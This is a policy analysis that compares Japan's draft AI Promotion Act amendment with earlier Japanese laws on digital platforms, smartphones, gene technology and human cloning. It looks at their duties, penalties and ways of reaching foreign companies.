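The draft amendment to the AI Promotion Act largely follows the pattern of Japan's recent laws on digital businesses, which also single out a few large companies, many of them foreign, and mostly rely on official recommendations and orders. However, the draft's duty to make AI safe is more open-ended than anything in those laws, and its reported fine is far smaller than the penalties Japan adopted for smartphone software in 2024. Japan has also made binding rules for genetic engineering, after 24 years of guidelines, and for human cloning, less than four years after scientists announced that they had cloned a sheep from an adult animal.

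### The platform transparency act of 2020

The Diet passed this law to protect businesses that sell through online marketplaces and app stores. It covers only platforms that the economy ministry, METI, designates by their sales, number of users or similar measures. The cabinet sets the minimum size for each type of business, and a platform that reaches it must notify METI. In April 2021, METI designated the first companies: Amazon, Rakuten, Yahoo, Apple and Google (Digital Policy Alert, *Designation of Amazon, Rakuten, Yahoo, Apple and Google*). It added TikTok's advertising business in June 2025 (Digital Policy Alert, *Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry adopted order designating TikTok*).

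The *Act on Improving Transparency and Fairness of Specified Digital Platforms* (2020; English text from Japanese Law Translation) requires a designated platform to tell sellers when it may refuse to serve them and what mainly determines their rank in search results. The platform must also handle complaints fairly, following METI's guidelines, and send METI a yearly report that includes a self-assessment. METI then evaluates the platform and publishes the result. Sellers can complain to METI, and the platform may not retaliate.

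If a platform does not disclose required information, METI publicly recommends a correction. If the platform ignores this without good reason, METI can order it to comply, and disobeying the order carries a fine of up to ¥1 million. If a platform handles complaints poorly, METI can only make a recommendation. In August 2024, METI issued recommendations to Amazon and Apple. Digital Policy Alert's *Published METI recommendations to Amazon, Apple and iTunes* explains that Amazon had not made clear to sellers that the product type they selected might differ from the category that determined their fees.

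The AI draft has almost the same sequence of recommendation, order and penalty, including the exception for companies with a good reason not to comply. But it would require much more than disclosure, and officials would have fewer ways to learn of a problem, because someone who gets instructions for making a pathogen from a chatbot will not report it, whereas a seller charged the wrong fee has a reason to complain to METI.

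The 2020 Act is stricter than the AI draft in one respect. A platform that does not send its yearly report, or lies in it, risks a fine of up to ¥500,000 even without a request from METI. The AI panel apparently does not plan to punish a provider for failing to report an incident unless officials have demanded a report. A penalty for concealing grave harm would therefore not depart radically from Japanese practice. Inspections would not be new either, since METI can already enter a platform's offices and examine its documents.

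#### Delivering an order abroad

According to METI's summary, the Act covers foreign as well as Japanese companies. It also provides a way to deliver a legal document to a company with no address in Japan, a problem the AI panel has yet to solve. If METI cannot deliver an order abroad, it can post a notice at the ministry, and the order takes effect six weeks later. If METI has asked a foreign authority to deliver the order and receives no proof of delivery, it may have to wait six months before posting the notice. The order would then take about seven and a half months to take effect.

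That may be acceptable in a dispute about sellers' fees, but it would be useless against an AI agent that is breaking into hospital servers. If the government copies this procedure into the AI amendment, it will also need to require foreign providers to name someone in Japan who can receive orders immediately. METI's guidelines under the 2020 Act cover the appointment of a manager in Japan, but mainly so that sellers have someone to deal with.

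### The 2025 platform law on harmful content

The Information Distribution Platform Act, in force since 1 April 2025, covers the largest social networks and other sites where people post. It gives victims of deepfakes a way to request removal. The communications ministry designates platforms mainly by how many people post on them.

A designated platform must investigate removal requests, employ people with enough expertise to deal with them, and normally answer within seven days. It must publish its criteria for removing posts and, every year, figures on its actions and an assessment of its own work. The law does not require it to delete anything, because officials thought a duty to delete would amount to censorship, according to the communications ministry's *論点整理（案）* (2025), a paper for a working group on online content. The ministry can demand reports from a platform, recommend improvements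 and then order them.

In the same paper, the ministry said that, as a general rule of Japanese lawmaking, a legal duty should be specific, clear and enforceable by the state. It was therefore unsure how to adapt the EU's rules for large platforms, which require them to assess and reduce broad risks to society but mostly let them choose the measures. The Japanese law requires platforms to assess only how they have handled posts, so they do not have to assess a new feature's possible harms before launching it.

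The AI draft is closer to the EU's approach, because the law itself would not specify the safety measures. This is the draft's clearest break with the earlier digital laws, though it has some precedent in Japan. Naoto Ikegai, a member of the working group on online content who later joined the one on the AI amendment, told the earlier group that the data protection law already contains fairly abstract duties, such as the duty to keep personal data secure.

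Foreign companies run most of the best-known platforms under this law, and a designated foreign platform has to give the ministry the name of a representative or agent in Japan. The AI amendment could easily include the same duty. According to the ministry's paper, the British regulator can ask a court to stop payment companies from serving a platform that keeps breaking the law, or to make internet providers block it. Japan has no such power, and in May 2025 the ministry asked its working group whether Japan needed something similar. The reported AI proposal does not include one, although such a power could put pressure on a paid service whose provider has no assets in Japan.

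### The smartphone competition act of 2024

The Diet passed the smartphone act in June 2024, and its main rules took effect on 18 December 2025. The act covers the dominant operating systems, app stores, browsers and search engines, in practice those of Apple and Google. It forbids specific conduct, such as blocking rival app stores or preventing app developers from using other payment systems. The companies must file regular compliance reports, and developers can complain to the Japan Fair Trade Commission, the competition regulator.

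For serious violations, the commission can impose a surcharge of 20% of the sales connected with the conduct, or 30% for repeat offenders, without waiting for the company to disobey an order. A company that made ¥50 billion in sales through an illegal restriction on app stores would owe ¥10 billion at the 20% rate. The ¥100 million penalty reported for the AI draft is 1% of that amount.

The government was willing to go much further against Apple and Google than it now plans to go against AI developers, probably in part because competition law already had surcharges. It also helps that the smartphone act lists the forbidden conduct, so a company can know in advance whether it is breaking the law, and that officials can calculate the sales involved. A weak safeguard against biological weapons brings in no separate income to base a surcharge on, and until the guidelines exist nobody can say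 exactly which safeguards are too weak. If the government wants direct penalties for unsafe AI later, it will first have to define the duties more precisely.

Enforcement also requires staff. To prepare for the smartphone act, the Fair Trade Commission increased its full-time staff for the work from 14 to 51 and its part-time digital analysts from seven to ten, according to the communications ministry's paper. The commission could also draw on METI's experience. Sakamaki (2025) reported in July 2025 that METI was preparing to hand over supervision of the Apple and Google app stores to the commission.

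J-AISI, by comparison, had only about 30 staff at the end of 2025. In their June 2026 opinion, 落合, 中室 and five other members of the Regulatory Reform Promotion Council acknowledged that Japan's enforcement in digital technology and AI was not always adequate by international standards. They complained that some large foreign companies had launched chatbots and AI agents without settling whether they complied with Japanese law, while it could take years to establish whether other new AI services were legal. They wanted better sanctions and more capacity to enforce the rules.

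### Where the ¥100 million probably comes from

The panel wants the fine set by reference to other digital laws. Nikkei reported a figure of ¥100 million, according to Infobae. That is already the maximum for a company that disobeys an order under the 2025 platform law, and since 2020 it has also been the maximum for disobeying the regulator's orders under the data protection law. It is 100 times the maximum under the platform transparency act. The government would therefore be choosing the higher of two existing levels, rather than a percentage of sales as in the smartphone act.

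Under both laws with the ¥100 million maximum, an individual who disobeys an order can also be imprisoned for up to a year or fined up to ¥1 million. This makes Faisal's report that the AI amendment includes a one-year prison term for individuals more plausible, though the panel has not confirmed it.

Reusing the maximum penalty from existing laws makes a bill easier to draft and defend, but those laws deal with smaller harms. The data protection law, for example, mostly protects people whose information a company has mishandled. The government would have to explain why the same maximum is enough for a developer that refuses to stop its AI from attacking hospitals.

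The data protection law may be a better model for acting quickly. In urgent cases involving serious harm to people's rights, its regulator can issue an order without first making a recommendation, which the reported AI proposal does not allow. After a serious data leak, a company must also send a preliminary report promptly, in practice within three to five days, and a full report, usually within 30 days. This is a Japanese precedent for asking AI providers for an early notice and then a full report.

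### Genetic engineering: from guidelines to a statute

Recombinant DNA technology joins genetic material from different sources, for instance to make bacteria produce human insulin. In the 1970s, some scientists feared that modified microbes could escape from a laboratory and spread disease. In 1979, Japan's education ministry and Science and Technology Agency issued guidelines that required stricter containment for riskier experiments. Safety committees at universities and other institutions reviewed experiments, and the government reviewed the riskier ones.

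The guidelines carried no penalties, but researchers had good reason to follow them because many worked at national universities or depended on public money, and their colleagues sat on the safety committees. As scientists gained experience and the feared accidents did not happen, the government relaxed the guidelines.

Japan adopted binding rules on modified organisms to join a treaty, not in response to an accident. The Cartagena Protocol, adopted in 2000, governs trade in modified organisms and their effects on biodiversity, and the Diet passed the rules needed to join it in 2003. Anyone who wants to release a modified organism into the environment, for example by planting a new kind of maize, must first get the government's approval. Releasing one without approval is an offence in itself. Laboratory researchers must contain modified organisms by prescribed methods or, where none is prescribed,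 get the government to confirm that their precautions are adequate.

If an accident lets organisms escape, the laboratory must take emergency measures and report the accident promptly. If it does not take those measures, officials can order it to. Officials can also inspect laboratories, and some ministers can send technical agencies to do so, which could be a useful model for J-AISI.

The gene law has much stricter pre-release rules than the AI draft, and it applies to organisms that never leave the laboratory. The AI draft requires no approval and probably would not cover a model that a developer uses only in-house. A foreign company that wants to export modified seeds to Japan can apply for approval, but it must appoint an administrator there. The government can also stop a shipment of seeds at a port, but it cannot block a chatbot this way.

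Waiting was a reasonable choice for gene technology because experience made the early fears look exaggerated. But officials have become more worried about AI as models have improved.

### Human cloning: a ban with prison terms

In February 1997, scientists in Scotland announced the birth of Dolly, a sheep cloned from an adult animal. Japan's education ministry issued a guideline against human cloning research at universities in 1998, so even here the government used soft law first. But the guideline did not bind private clinics, and in November 2000 the Diet passed a law on human cloning that applied to everyone.

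The law makes it a crime to place a cloned human embryo, or certain mixtures of human and animal embryos, in a womb. The maximum penalty is ten years in prison, a fine of ¥10 million or both. Prosecutors do not have to show that the person ignored a warning or an order. Scientists who want to create certain embryos for research must notify the government and normally wait 60 days, during which officials can order them to change their plans.

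A ban on human cloning was fairly easy to write because it targeted a single physical act. Few people in Japan stood to gain from cloning, and the main objection was that it violated human dignity, so the Diet did not need evidence from accidents. Gene technology, by contrast, was already producing medicines, and its risks varied by experiment.

High-performance AI has more in common with gene technology, since the same model can help a bank find flaws in its servers and help a criminal exploit them. Banning such models would also prevent their beneficial uses. A narrower offence modelled on the cloning law might work, such as knowingly selling a model that gives the public usable instructions for making a biological weapon. A short notice period before release, similar to the 60-day wait, would let officials ask about weapons tests while the developer could still add safeguards, but the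 reported draft does not require one.

### The laws side by side

| Law | Who has duties | Main duty | How officials learn of problems | What leads to a penalty | How it reaches foreign companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI draft amendment, 2026 (proposed) | Providers of high-performance AI with enough use in Japan | Take safety measures and report grave harm or concrete risks | Incident reports and answers to officials | Refusing a report that officials demand, or disobeying an order | Covers services used in Japan; enforcement still unsettled |
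| Platform transparency act, 2020 | Designated marketplaces, app stores and advertising platforms | Disclose terms and handle complaints fairly | Yearly reports, sellers' complaints and inspections | Disobeying an order; failing to report; obstructing an inspection | Covers them explicitly; can serve orders by public notice |
| Platform law on harmful content, in force since 2025 | Designated large social networks and similar sites | Answer removal requests and publish criteria | Published yearly figures and reports that officials demand | Mainly disobeying an order | Requires a representative or agent in Japan |
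| Smartphone act, 2024 | In practice, Apple and Google | Avoid listed anti-competitive conduct | Compliance reports, complaints and investigations | Serious violations themselves | Applies to their business in Japan; surcharge based on sales |
| Gene technology law, 2003 | Anyone using modified organisms | Get approval before release; contain organisms in laboratories | Applications, accident reports and inspections | Release without approval, or disobeying an order | Border controls and an administrator in Japan |
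| Cloning law, 2000 | Everyone | Do not place cloned or certain mixed embryos in a womb | Research notifications, inspections and police work | The forbidden act itself | Applies to acts in Japan |

### Does Japan always prefer soft law?

Japan does not always prefer soft law, as this small sample of five laws shows. The smartphone act punishes serious violations directly, and the cloning law carries a maximum sentence of ten years in prison. Even the mild transparency act provides for orders, inspections and fines.

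Japan often starts with soft law and keeps it for as long as officials think it works. Under the transparency act, platforms' voluntary efforts should come first and the state should interfere no more than necessary. This is close to the thinking behind agile governance, which METI later applied to AI. 日本時事新聞 reports that the outline of the AI amendment also keeps voluntary action as the rule for most AI, with an exception for grave risks.

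Japan tends to move to binding law for practical reasons. The gene technology law came with a treaty, and the smartphone act followed a similar EU law. The AI draft has some of the same causes, since the working group pointed to rules in the EU and California and to companies that had not cooperated with investigations. In August 2026, before the working group met, One Asia Lawyers Group warned Japanese companies to treat the existing AI rules as a stage rather than the final system.

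The AI draft has also arrived quickly by Japanese standards. The panel presented it four years after the release of ChatGPT and about two and a half years after the ministries issued the AI Guidelines for Business. Japan took more than two decades to move from guidelines to a statute on gene technology. The AI draft's timing is closer to that of the cloning law, though its content is cautious.

### Where the comparisons fail

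The earlier laws offer the least guidance on regulating developers abroad. In 1979, the Japanese government could influence gene technology because the laboratories it wanted to regulate were in Japan and many depended on its money. It does not fund OpenAI or Anthropic, and their most important tests take place outside Japan. Japanese safety committees could inspect modified bacteria on site, but J-AISI needs the developer's permission to examine a model in California.

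The digital laws are a better guide because they already apply to foreign companies. But Apple and Google sell phones, advertising and apps in Japan, and Amazon has warehouses and thousands of sellers there, so all three have a lot to lose. A large AI developer with a Tokyo subsidiary is in a similar position, but a small one that serves Japanese users only through a website is not. A developer that publishes a model's weights could even withdraw from Japan while people there kept using the model.

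An unfair app-store rule also harms the market where the company operates, so the problem largely disappears if the company leaves Japan. An AI developer that leaves Japan could still supply a model that someone abroad uses to attack a Japanese power company. Threatening to exclude a company from the Japanese market works for smartphones, but Japan would need help from the developer's own government to counter this kind of attack.
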